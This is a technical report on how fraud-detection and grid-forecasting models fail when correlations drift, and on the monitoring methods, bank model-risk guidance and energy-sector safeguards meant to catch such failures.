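Label delay can make recall look better than it is, because investigators check the alerts first. The invented bank from earlier flags every payment from a data-centre address (feature S). After the fraudsters move to home connections, S marks only 200 of 1,000 frauds, so recall is 20%. Suppose investigators confirm those 200 at once, but only a quarter of the other 800 victims complain within two weeks. At that point the bank knows of 400 frauds and calculates a recall of 50%.

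If a quarter of complaints usually arrive in the first two weeks, the bank can multiply the early complaints by four to estimate the total. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, warns that such estimates become unreliable when customers start reporting fraud faster or slower than before. The bank can also use early signals as temporary labels. *Mind the gap* describes how Meta uses customers' behaviour after a transaction to label those who may not pay. These labels are noisier than the real ones, but they are recent, and a live trial produced a statistically significant rise in revenue.

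Some labels never arrive. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses the term *selective labels* for cases where people see the outcome only if they accept, as when a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The same is true of a blocked payment, which never leads to a dispute.

Some systems label every blocked payment as fraud when they retrain. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that legitimate payments the model blocked by mistake are then labelled as fraud in the training data for later models. Leaving out blocked payments avoids those errors, but the new model then has no recent examples of the payments the old one blocked.

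### The population stability index

Since labels come late, many companies watch the inputs instead. The usual measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares how often each range or category of a feature occurs now with how often it occurred in the reference data:

PSI = Σ over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is zero if no share has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary levels and traces them to a writer named Lewis. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. Some companies set the upper level at 0.2 instead. SentiLink, for example, checks its models' scores and inputs every week and treats values above 0.2 as red and those between 0.1 and 0.2 as yellow, according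 to Fantes.

In the invented example, S has two bins, present and absent. A privacy relay that sends genuine customers' traffic through data centres, together with the fraudsters' move, raises the share of payments with S from 1.79% to 10.1%:

PSI = (0.101 − 0.0179) × ln(0.101 / 0.0179) + (0.899 − 0.9821) × ln(0.899 / 0.9821) ≈ 0.15

| What has changed | Payments with S | PSI | Precision of S | Recall of S |
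|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.79% | 0 | 44.7% | 80% |
| The relay launches | 10.7% | 0.17 | 7.5% | 80% |
| The relay launches and the fraudsters move | 10.1% | 0.15 | 2.0% | 20% |
| Only the fraudsters move | 1.19% | 0.0025 | 16.8% | 20% |

An alarm set at 0.2 would not go off in any row. Once the relay has launched, the fraudsters' move lowers the index because fewer payments carry S, even though the model has become much worse.

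When only the fraudsters behave differently, the index barely changes because it measures P(x), the mix of inputs, and frauds make up a tiny part of that mix. The model's errors come from the change in P(y given x), the probability that a given input is fraudulent, which nobody can calculate without labels.

A more sensitive alarm may not help when fraud is rare. In this example, fraud makes up 1% of payments. With 100,000 payments, the drop in the share with S from 1.79% to 1.19% is far too large to be chance, so a significance test would detect it. At the euro-area card fraud rate of 0.016%, a million payments include 160 frauds, and the number of payments with S would fall from about 10,126 to 10,030. That drop of 96 is within the ordinary variation between batches of a million payments.

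Significance tests also flag changes that don't matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a customer base goes from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, a common test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%. The PSI's fixed levels, by contrast, don't account for the sample size or the number of bins. The PSI also becomes infinite when a new category appears, such as a new operating system, unless someone merges that category with another.

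Solozobov tested input monitoring on the Vesta payment data, using a simple fraud model and a monitoring score that combined changes in the features, the model's scores and its uncertainty. After noise was added to three features, the monitoring score moved in all five monthly periods. In the first, the model's F1 score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise, so the model had not got worse. Solozobov then relabelled more and more frauds as genuine without changing the features. By the fifth period F1 had fallen to 0.008, compared with 0.142 without relabelling, but the monitoring score was the same as before. Part of that fall reflects the lower fraud rate. The monitor also could not have detected the relabelling, because it uses no labels and only the labels had changed.

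### Drift detectors that use outcomes

Once labels are available, software can watch the model's errors directly. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length to the rate of change. It works as follows, according to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, the documentation for a software library:

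1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Cut the window at different points and compare the average on either side of each cut.
3. If the two averages differ by more than a set threshold, report a change and discard everything before the cut.

Suppose the window contains 1,000 investigated alerts. In the older 600, 45% were fraud, and in the newer 400, 20% were. If the threshold for that split is 17 percentage points, the 25-point drop exceeds it, so ADWIN reports a change and keeps only the newer 400. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often the method raises false alarms or misses a change. ADWIN can also monitor an input, such as the share of payments with S. This requires no labels, but it can't show whether the link between S and fraud has changed.

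*ROSFD* (Vivek, 2025) tested three detectors, ADWIN, DDM and EDDM, as triggers for retraining. DDM responds when the error rate rises, and EDDM to changes in the distance between errors. The study trained ten kinds of classifier on 30% of each of five datasets, then fed them the rest in batches. Without a detector, a model retrained when its score dropped. The table shows the results for an adaptive random forest, which replaces outdated trees as data arrives.

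| Dataset | No detector | DDM | EDDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.819 | 0.824 | 0.833 | 0.920 |
| Credit cards | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.769 |
| Flooding attacks on a network | 0.981 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| Ethereum fraud | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Phishing | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Vivek calls these figures AUC but calculates them as the average of recall and the share of genuine cases left unflagged. ADWIN had the best or joint best score on four of the five datasets, but it triggered retraining more often. On the network attack data, it triggered more than 100 retrainings with no gain, and Vivek prefers using no detector there.

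These results are little evidence of how a bank would fare. The split between training and later data was random, so the initial model had already trained on cases from throughout each dataset, and much of ADWIN's advantage may come from training more often. The detectors also received the correct answers immediately after each batch.

Ignoring real delays in labelling and deployment can overstate how well drift detectors limit the loss of performance, by up to 39.86% in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* (Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues). The paper compared 16 ways of scheduling retraining on about 1.1 million transactions from the bank BGL BNP Paribas, covering 5.6 years. The model had to predict whether the bank would accept or refuse a transaction. The bank typically waits 10 days for a label and another 28 days to check and deploy a new model.

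The bank's data also shows that a short decline can be hard to interpret. Without retraining, the model's score ranged from 0.517 to 0.610, where 1 is perfect, but it fell only from 0.560 in the first test batch to 0.544 in the last. An alarm based on the scores from the best months would have gone off during much of the remaining time.

### Predicting errors before the labels arrive

Sethi and colleagues, who work at Mastercard, designed PRODEM to estimate a fraud model's errors during the label delay. It adds a second, more complex neural network, the *meta-model*, which receives the same inputs as the fraud model. The meta-model learns to reproduce the fraud model's scores and to estimate the probability that each decision is wrong. If the fraud model flags a payment and the meta-model estimates that this is probably an error, PRODEM counts a false positive. It typically raises an alarm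 when the estimated number of false positives or the ratio of false to true alerts exceeds its baseline by 25%, or when the estimated share of fraud caught, measured by value, falls by 25%.

The researchers tested PRODEM on nine months of transactions (more than three million a month) and nine months of account data (about five million accounts a month). They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the meta-model on its errors in the third. They used the remaining six months, numbered 1 to 6 in the table, for testing.

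| Result | Transactions | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of PRODEM's error predictions | 66% | 68% |
| Recall of PRODEM's error predictions | 64% | 65% |
| Month of PRODEM's alarm | 4 | 4 |
| Month of the other four methods' alarms | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 |
| False positives, month 1 to 6: actual change | +201% | +173% |
| False positives, month 1 to 6: estimated change | +170% | +144% |
| Share of fraud value caught: actual change | −55.6% | −32.4% |
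| Share of fraud value caught: estimated change | −34.1% | −51.3% |

PRODEM tracked false positives fairly well. Its estimates of the fraud caught were less accurate, too optimistic on one dataset and too pessimistic on the other. The published formula for that estimate, unlike the one for false positives, divides by the total value of real fraud, which the bank doesn't know until the labels arrive.

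The head start of one or two months depends on when the meta-model's training labels arrive. The alarm came four months after the end of the month used to train the meta-model. If labels took six months to arrive, the meta-model could not have been trained in time to raise the alarm.

A meta-model can also depend on a fragile correlation. Suppose the invented bank trains one before anything changes, and it learns that 55.3% of payments flagged for S are genuine and that 0.2% of unflagged payments are fraud. If the relay launches, the number of flagged payments jumps, and so does the estimated number of false positives, which warns the bank. If only the fraudsters change their behavior, the meta-model still applies the old error rates. Adding up its probabilities would give about 658 false positives and 201 missed frauds, so the fraud model would appear to have improved, when the true numbers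 are 990 and 800.

### Letting some flagged payments through

The most direct way to get missing labels is to approve a small random sample of the payments the model would block, then wait to see which ones customers dispute. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* describes a broader version in which a company always approves a certain percentage of all transactions.

Suppose the invented bank releases 2% of flagged payments. Before the changes, it would release 36 payments, about 16 of them fraudulent. After both changes, it would release 202, about four of them fraudulent. If S were still as reliable as before, about 90 of the 202 would be fraudulent, so even this small sample would leave little doubt that S had failed.

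If the average fraud is €400, the sample costs about €6,400 while the rule works and €1,600 after it fails. The bank could limit the cost by excluding large payments, but then it would learn nothing about them. The sample doesn't shorten the label delay, and it measures precision but not recall. In retraining, each released payment must be given a weight of fifty, because it represents fifty flagged ones.

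Random selection can also improve the use of investigators' time. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) study insurers who investigate only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In their simulations, a model that learned only from those claims could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it was trained on. Choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to their predicted risk, appeared to solve this. A claim rated at 40% would be forty times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 1%. But the simulated pattern of fraud never changed, so the result doesn't show whether this method helps a model keep up with changes in fraud.

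### Running a second model in parallel

A bank can also have a second model score the same payments without acting on them. If the two models disagree, something may have changed. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that uses such disagreement and is designed to ignore harmless shifts. They tested it on standard benchmarks and hospital data, not payments.

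The second model needs to use different signals from the first, because if both relied on S, they would fail together and go on agreeing. Suppose one model flags payments with S and the other flags payments to accounts already reported for fraud (feature C). Before the changes, the models have 490 flagged payments in common, and 480 of these are frauds. If the fraudsters move to home connections, the overlap falls to 130. This drop can be detected without labels, and it is a much clearer warning than a PSI of 0.0025 because nearly all the payments in the overlap are frauds.

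A second model costs money to build and maintain, and selective labels make it hard to compare with the first. If the working model blocks a payment that the second model would have approved, the bank doesn't learn which was right unless the payment falls in the random sample.

### Declining to decide

A model can also pass unfamiliar cases to a person or a slower system, which researchers call *abstention*. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) describes one way to identify these cases. Its tool first runs the model on known examples and records how poorly each one fits what the model has learned. A developer can then have the model abstain on any new case that fits worse than, say, 99% of those examples. The tool was built for models that analyse computer code, so it doesn't show how well this works for fraud detection.

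Abstention suits the earlier grid example, in which a stability classifier had not been trained on the network with one line out of service. If the strangeness score reflects the network layout, the operator can send such cases to the physical simulation. Abstention would achieve little in the payment example, because the bank has seen plenty of payments with S and a fraudster on a home connection looks like any other customer.

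The review workload can also grow quickly. A model that abstains on 1% of a million payments leaves 10,000 to review, and a change in technology could make many more payments look unusual on the same day.

### When retraining helps and when it makes things worse

Retraining works well if the new labels are right. After both changes, the invented bank's old model finds only about 133 frauds in the 1,790 payments that investigators can check. A model with the current rates for S and C would rank payments with C first and find about 602.

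Retraining on a year of data would not achieve this if only the last month came after the changes. In the pooled data, S would appear on 75% of frauds and 1.75% of genuine payments, giving a likelihood ratio of 43, but the current ratio is 2. Training on the last month alone would give the right ratio but use only a twelfth of the fraud examples. Simonetto and colleagues therefore compare several lengths of training window before they compare retraining schedules.

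Wrong labels can entrench the old correlation. Suppose the bank blocks every payment with S and records all of them as fraud. After both changes, it blocks 10,100 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, and customers report the 800 frauds it missed. The records now show 10,900 frauds, 93% of them with S, and no genuine payments with S. A model retrained on these records would treat S as proof of fraud, and a test on the same records would appear to confirm this.

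A model retrained on correct labels can still learn a new fragile correlation. If the fraudsters' home connections all come from one internet provider, the retrained model will use that provider as a sign of fraud, which will work only until they switch again. The retrained model therefore needs the same checks as the original before it goes live. At BGL BNP Paribas, security policies already forbid feeding live data to a model without manual checks. This slows retraining but gives someone a chance to notice that every payment with S has the same label.

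## What assurance do banks and their supervisors apply?

People other than the developers also check a bank's fraud model. *Model risk management* is the set of procedures a bank uses to test, approve, monitor and correct its models. In the US, the main guidance comes from the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On 17 April 2026 they issued the current version, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. It replaced the April 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering law (SR 21-8).

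To see what these procedures might catch, suppose the invented bank from earlier submits its fraud model for validation. The model uses a data-centre address (feature S) and a payee account already reported for fraud (feature C) as clues. S is the stronger clue until a privacy relay gives honest customers data-centre addresses and the fraudsters move to home connections.

### From purpose to development tests

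Under SR 26-2, development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data, methods and tests. A statement such as "detect card fraud" would not lead anybody to question S. A more useful statement would specify which payments the model will score and how long the bank expects to use it before retraining. If the bank expects to use it for a year, developers have a reason to ask whether each input will still mean the same thing at the end of it.

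The purpose also affects how much scrutiny the model gets. The agencies judge a model's *materiality* by its purpose and its *exposure*, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's decisions. A model that screens every card payment would probably be highly material. For a model the bank considers immaterial, risk management may amount to listing it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material.

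Neither purpose nor exposure depends on how quickly an input can go out of date. The agencies' separate concept of *inherent risk* could cover this, because it includes the model's assumptions and the quality of its data, but only if someone recognises that "S will keep predicting fraud" is an assumption.

The agencies list development tests that a bank may use, including out-of-time tests, comparisons of alternative assumptions, and checks on whether the data is relevant. An out-of-time test could expose the problem with S if the relay launched during the test period, but a single figure for the whole period would understate the drop in precision. Suppose the test covers three months of 100,000 payments each, and in the third month the relay puts S on 3% of genuine payments. The precision of S is 44.7% in each of the first two months and 21.2% in the third, but 32.7% over all three months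 together.

Late labels limit this test too. If customers can take six months to report fraud, the newest month with complete labels is six months old.

### What an independent reviewer can find

The agencies use *effective challenge* to mean critical analysis by experts who understand the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. This step is the most likely to expose S in advance, because a reviewer can imagine a relay that does not exist yet. A fraud investigator could explain why criminals rent servers, and a colleague who knows the phone market could ask what might send honest customers through the same servers. But a fraud model can have hundreds of inputs, and reviewers may have time to discuss only a few.

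Reviewers also assess *conceptual soundness*, which covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. SR 26-2 acknowledges that, for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with another model may be more practical than evaluating the theory. Subasi and colleagues found that explanation tools can disagree about which features matter, although a list with S near the top would at least give reviewers a reason to question the model's use of S. A comparison with another model could even count in favour of using S, because a rival model that used only C would have about twice the fragile model's log loss on past payments.

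The new guidance is less specific about who should review models. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, the 2011 guidance dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. In SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than how the bank is organised. This is partly right, since a separate department would still miss S if it only repeated a random-split test. However, a developer whose bonus depends on this year's fraud losses has a reason to keep S, and a reviewer with the same manager may find it hard to object.

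### Approval and monitoring

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may require earlier use. In that case, they suggest paying more attention to the model's limitations and considering controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Fraud teams are likely to need this exception often. When a new gang appears, the bank may want a retrained model within days, and much of the recent fraud in its training data will come from that gang. The models most likely to have learned a gang's habits may therefore be in use before anyone has validated them.

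Approval is a good time to write down what would make a feature fail. In the example, S becomes less precise than C once it appears on about 2.1% of all payments, up from 1.8% in the training data. The bank could make 2.1% the trigger for a review, since it can measure that share without fraud labels. The relay would set off this trigger, but the fraudsters' move would not, because it makes S rarer. SR 26-2 supports such a trigger only in general terms, by suggesting that a monitoring plan may include regular reviews of known limitations and procedures for responding to problems.

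After launch, *outcomes analysis* compares the model's predictions with what happened. It would expose the failure of S, but only after the labels arrive. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected given changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions. That list does not explicitly include criminals adapting to the model, although "data relevance" is broad enough to cover it.

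Orrick notes that the new guidance drops the detailed discussion of several monitoring methods, including early-warning metrics, parallel outcomes analysis and override analysis. Early-warning metrics measure performance soon after launch, when few final outcomes are available. Parallel outcomes analysis tests the original and adjusted versions of a model against the same results. Override analysis examines cases where staff reject the model's output.

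Override analysis could work well for the invented bank. Suppose investigators check every payment flagged for S and clear the genuine ones. They would clear 55% before anything changed, 93% after the relay launched, and 83% if only the fraudsters moved. The population stability index barely changed in that last case. But if the bank blocks flagged payments automatically instead of having people review them, there are no decisions to analyse. Banks remain free to use all these methods, but the guidance no longer explains them.

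### Recalibrate, override or rebuild?

When performance falls well short of expectations, SR 26-2 suggests considering an adjustment, a recalibration or a new model. Recalibration rescales the scores so that predicted fraud matches observed fraud, which may not be enough when a model relies on a fragile feature. After both changes, the bank's old model predicts about 2,870 frauds in 100,000 payments, when there are only 1,000. Recalibration can correct that total, but if it raises or lowers all the scores together, investigators will still check the same payments and miss most of the fraud. A validator who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

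An *overlay*, a manual adjustment to the model's output, could do much better. If the bank told investigators to ignore S and check every payment with C, they would find almost as many frauds as with a fully retrained model. The bank could apply the overlay the same day, but only if it already knows that S is the problem.

### What the US guidance leaves out

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick. SR 26-2 may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses unusually many or unusually complex models, or whose activities go beyond traditional community banking.

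SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. An examiner therefore could not criticise a bank simply because its fraud team skipped an out-of-time test. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This matters for fraud detection, where hand-written rules often work alongside a classifier. A rule that blocks every payment from a data centre depends on the same fragile correlation as a classifier that has learned to use S, and it would fail for the same reason. The bank might validate the classifier under the guidance but not the rule. (If an analyst chose the rule after a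 statistical study, it is less clear which side of the line it falls on.)

Generative AI and agentic AI are also outside the scope, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. Other AI models are covered, including most of the fraud detectors described so far. The agencies expect banks to determine suitable controls for anything outside the scope through their own governance.

Nothing has replaced the 2021 anti-money-laundering statement. Orrick says the statement had clarified how to avoid duplicate testing and allow rapid updates, both of which matter to teams trying to keep up with criminals. Anti-money-laundering models now come under the general guidance if they meet the new definition.

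### Is flexibility a good idea?

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change in a 1 May 2026 speech that appears in InsuranceNewsNet's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She argued that supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technology might need a different approach. The OCC has also argued that a lack of investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance," as quoted in regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025).

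There is a good practical case for letting banks choose when to validate fraud models. Under a fixed yearly schedule, a bank could approve S in January and not review it again until the following January, even if the relay launched in February. A bank that sets its own schedule could review S as soon as its share of payments rises.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, fitted large language models badly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being called guidance. It also predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and challenge their AI. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*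 (Stanley, 2026) similarly argues that banks must still deal with the risks when regulators have no definitive guidance.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat also asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Her concern was mainly AI-enabled cyber risk, and much of the wider argument is about generative AI and agents. Neither side has said much about ordinary fraud classifiers.

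A bank already has a financial reason to find fragile features that let fraud through, because it bears some of the losses. It has less reason to find those that cause false alarms. If its fraud detector starts flagging thousands of honest customers, much of the harm falls on them through declined payments and wasted time, and the bank may never find out how many left as a result. A voluntary standard is therefore more likely to work for missed fraud than for wrongly declined payments.

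### Have the agencies asked for comment on AI?

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three agencies would soon issue a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request had apparently not appeared by early December. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported that the agencies had already asked banks about their use and control of AI in March 2021.

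Supervisors have sought comment on related subjects. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes an FDIC request for comment on its technology examinations, including questions on AI threats and on how to tell controlled experiments from unsafe ones. Federal Reserve staff are also helping the Financial Stability Board, an international body, collect comments on its draft practices for adopting AI, according to Bowman's *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That consultation ran until 22 July, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (2026).

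The OCC has filled part of the gap on its own. On 4 November 2026, it introduced a framework for examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new term for AI. The framework lists fraud detection among the uses that examiners may review, but a footnote leaves models that are neither generative nor agentic under the April guidance. The framework creates no new requirements for banks (National Law Review, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*).

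In *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to look more closely at AI systems that release fraud holds. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights a warning that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems that change through updates, prompts or a vendor's modifications. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary fraud classifier, because customers and criminals change their behavior even when the model stays the same.

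### When many banks buy the same model

Banks often buy fraud scores or device data from a vendor, which may keep its code, training data and methods secret. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still understand the product's design, development data and performance, and keep checking its results. Even without seeing inside the model, a bank that has the IP address for each payment can measure the vendor's precision separately for payments from data centres and from home connections. A sudden difference between the two would suggest that the vendor's model relies on something like S.

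PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a law firm's warning that vendors can add AI features or switch the underlying model under a contract signed before those features existed. The firm recommends contract terms that require notice of material changes. Such notice would help a fraud team explain why a score of 80 means something different from what it meant last month.

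The agencies also ask banks to consider *aggregate risk*, which arises when several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. If a bank's models for checking logins, new accounts and payments all use S, one privacy relay could damage all three at once. The bank could spot this shared dependence from a list of its models only if the list included each model's main inputs as well as its name and owner.

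The same problem can arise between banks. Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance that an important fraud feature will fail in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of all ten in the same year would be one in ten billion. If all ten banks rely on the same vendor's score, it could be as high as one in ten, and a criminal who learns to beat that score can use the same method at every bank. The vendor sees fraud at all ten banks, so it may notice a change sooner than any of them. But each bank validates only its own use of the score and may not know which others depend on it.

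The agencies are also revising their guidance on vendors. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), the proposal would match oversight to the risk of each relationship and let banks accept some remaining risk. It also covers the use of consortia and, like SR 26-2, would not be enforceable. Comments were due by 16 November 2026.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

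Supervisors elsewhere have drawn the boundaries differently, including the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority in SS1/23, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions in Guideline E-23, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore in its draft guidelines.

| Guidance | Status | Who it is for | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US SR 26-2 | Issued 17 April 2026 | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Excludes generative and agentic AI |
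| UK SS1/23 | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Banks approved to use their own models for capital requirements | General principles apply to AI models |
| Canada E-23 | Published September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027 | Federally regulated financial institutions | Counts AI and machine learning methods as models |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Draft of November 2025, open for comment until 31 January 2026 | All financial institutions | Includes generative AI and AI agents |

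Under SS1/23, banks should also consider applying relevant controls to complex rules that materially affect decisions, even if they are not models. A UK bank would therefore have more reason than a US bank to review a rule that blocks data-centre addresses.

Under SS1/23, the development data should represent the customers and products for which the bank will use the model. Checking this could expose a sampling artefact, such as training data from only one region. It would not expose S, because the bank's records correctly represented its customers until the relay launched.

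SS1/23 addresses drift by saying that banks should check whether changes in products, clients or markets mean a model needs adjusting or replacing. E-23 also covers monitoring throughout a model's life, and Singapore's draft includes controls for data, testing, monitoring and changes to AI systems. These expectations would help a bank respond after S begins to fail. To find S before it fails, someone at the bank would still have to ask what could break its link to fraud.

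### What is known about practice?

Public information about what examiners check is limited. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 report based on unnamed sources, says the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also ask about vendors, customer data, human oversight and "kill switches". According to the sources, examiners are gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. None of the reported questions is about whether a model's inputs will remain reliable.

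Neither the guidance nor this reporting provides evidence that validation catches fragile features. For that, a bank or supervisor would have to publish how many such features reviewers found before launch and how many they found only after a model failed. Banks have good reasons to keep these details private, because a list of weak features would help criminals.

A supervisor could avoid this problem with a controlled test, giving several banks' validation teams the same model with a fragile feature planted in its data and counting how many teams noticed. Variant V of the Bank Account Fraud dataset would suit this test because two of its columns stop helping to predict fraud after six months. If the teams saw only the first six months of data, an ordinary test would not reveal that the columns were fragile, so the count would show how much the reviewers' own judgement adds.

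## What assurance do energy companies and their regulators apply?

Energy companies assume that any component can fail, and they design the system to limit the damage. This habit comes from running boilers, turbines and high-voltage lines, and it is older than banks' practice of trying to establish that a fraud model is sound before relying on it. For a predictive model, designing for failure means setting safe operating limits, testing the model offline and then alongside existing tools, leaving an operator in charge, and keeping a fallback that works without the model. These steps can limit the harm when a fragile correlation stops holding, though they may not identify it in advance.

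### A load forecaster, from testing to the control room

In the invented region from earlier, rooftop solar panels cut noon demand on the grid from 1,000 MW to 850 MW on sunny days. The grid operator wants to replace an old forecasting tool with a machine learning model. The model relies heavily on the previous day's demand, so when an overcast day follows a sunny one, the model's noon forecast is 150 MW too low.

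The operator first decides how large an error the grid can survive. Suppose it holds 250 MW in reserve and its largest generator produces 150 MW. If the grid must be able to lose that generator at any moment, the forecast can be at most 100 MW too low. The operator can also limit the model's inputs, for example by not using it when temperatures are outside the range in its training data.

Next, the operator tests the model offline on days outside its training data. The operator measures the average error, counts how often the noon forecast was more than 100 MW too low, and separately checks overcast days that follow sunny ones. It can also repeat the test with twice as many simulated solar panels.

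The model then runs alongside the old tool, forecasting live demand, but the control room doesn't use its forecasts. Suppose its average daily error is 20 MW smaller than the old tool's, and the difference between their errors varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 100 MW. After 90 days, the standard error of that average difference is 100/√90, or 10.5 MW, so the improvement is probably real, although the true uncertainty is larger because similar weather often lasts several days. But 90 winter days would include few sunny noons. If the old tool also relies on yesterday's demand, both will fail on the same days, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

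Once the model is in use, the operator compares its forecasts with meter readings. At 10 a.m. on the overcast day, the model's forecast was 820 MW and the meters show 900 MW. This 80 MW error exceeds the operator's 50 MW trigger, which is set well below the 100 MW limit because the error may grow by noon and extra generators take time to start. If the model's usual errors at 10 a.m. follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 MW, chance alone would set off the trigger on about two mornings a year.

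The fallback takes the current reading and adds the usual rise between 10 a.m. and noon on overcast days, say 80 MW. Its forecast of 980 MW is only 20 MW too low. It doesn't use yesterday's demand, so it avoids the model's error. It can't forecast tomorrow's demand, so the operator would need another method for that, and probably more reserve.

The same steps suit a plant's anomaly detector, where the fallback might be ordinary limit alarms and a check that a tank's level agrees with the measured flows.

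How much protection a model needs depends on what it is used for. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory in the US, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) say that high-consequence uses such as autonomous grid protection may need a fallback and manual control, while customer energy reports can be more automated. ERCOT hopes machine learning will help its operators decide faster in critical moments. Those moments may be the least like the training data, so operators need to know when to use the model and when to ignore it.

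### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on using AI in operational technology (OT). They wrote it with the FBI, the AI security centre of the US National Security Agency, and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies ask companies to consider first whether an established tool would do the job.

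The agencies list drift among the risks and note that a change in a production process can affect a model's performance. They advise companies to set safe operating bounds, log the model's inputs and outputs, and watch for anomalies. For a model that recommends maintenance, they suggest a statistical check for outliers in the predicted downtime. That check would catch a sudden jump in the predictions but miss a model that keeps predicting the usual downtime while the machines wear out faster.

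Testing should start on equipment built for the purpose, then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then to the working plant. Simulation alone is not enough. Blakely's neural detectors caught sensor drift in a simulated plant but mostly missed it in a real one.

The agencies also want companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to include the model's failure in their safety and incident plans. Staff need to keep their manual skills and learn to check the model against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, because the fallback may not work without these skills.

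The agencies' strongest warning is that AI such as large language models (LLMs), which can invent plausible but false information, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They place LLMs mainly in business networks, perhaps working on exported plant data, and predictive models closer to the machinery. They also warn that AI in general, including predictive models, may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. They urge caution with any system that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

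The agencies recommend continuously updating models with new plant data, but Shi and colleagues found that rolling updates could cause a detector to classify a long attack as normal. The agencies also warn about poisoned data and recommend validating models before deployment. A company would still have to decide which new data to trust, which is difficult while an alarm is sounding.

The guidance includes a fictional plan for a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The only risk it lists alongside these targets is that the company might replace equipment too early. It doesn't list the opposite error, a generator failing without warning, which a fragile feature could cause after a change of supplier or fuel. Because failures are rare, results against the business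 targets could also look good for months despite this problem.

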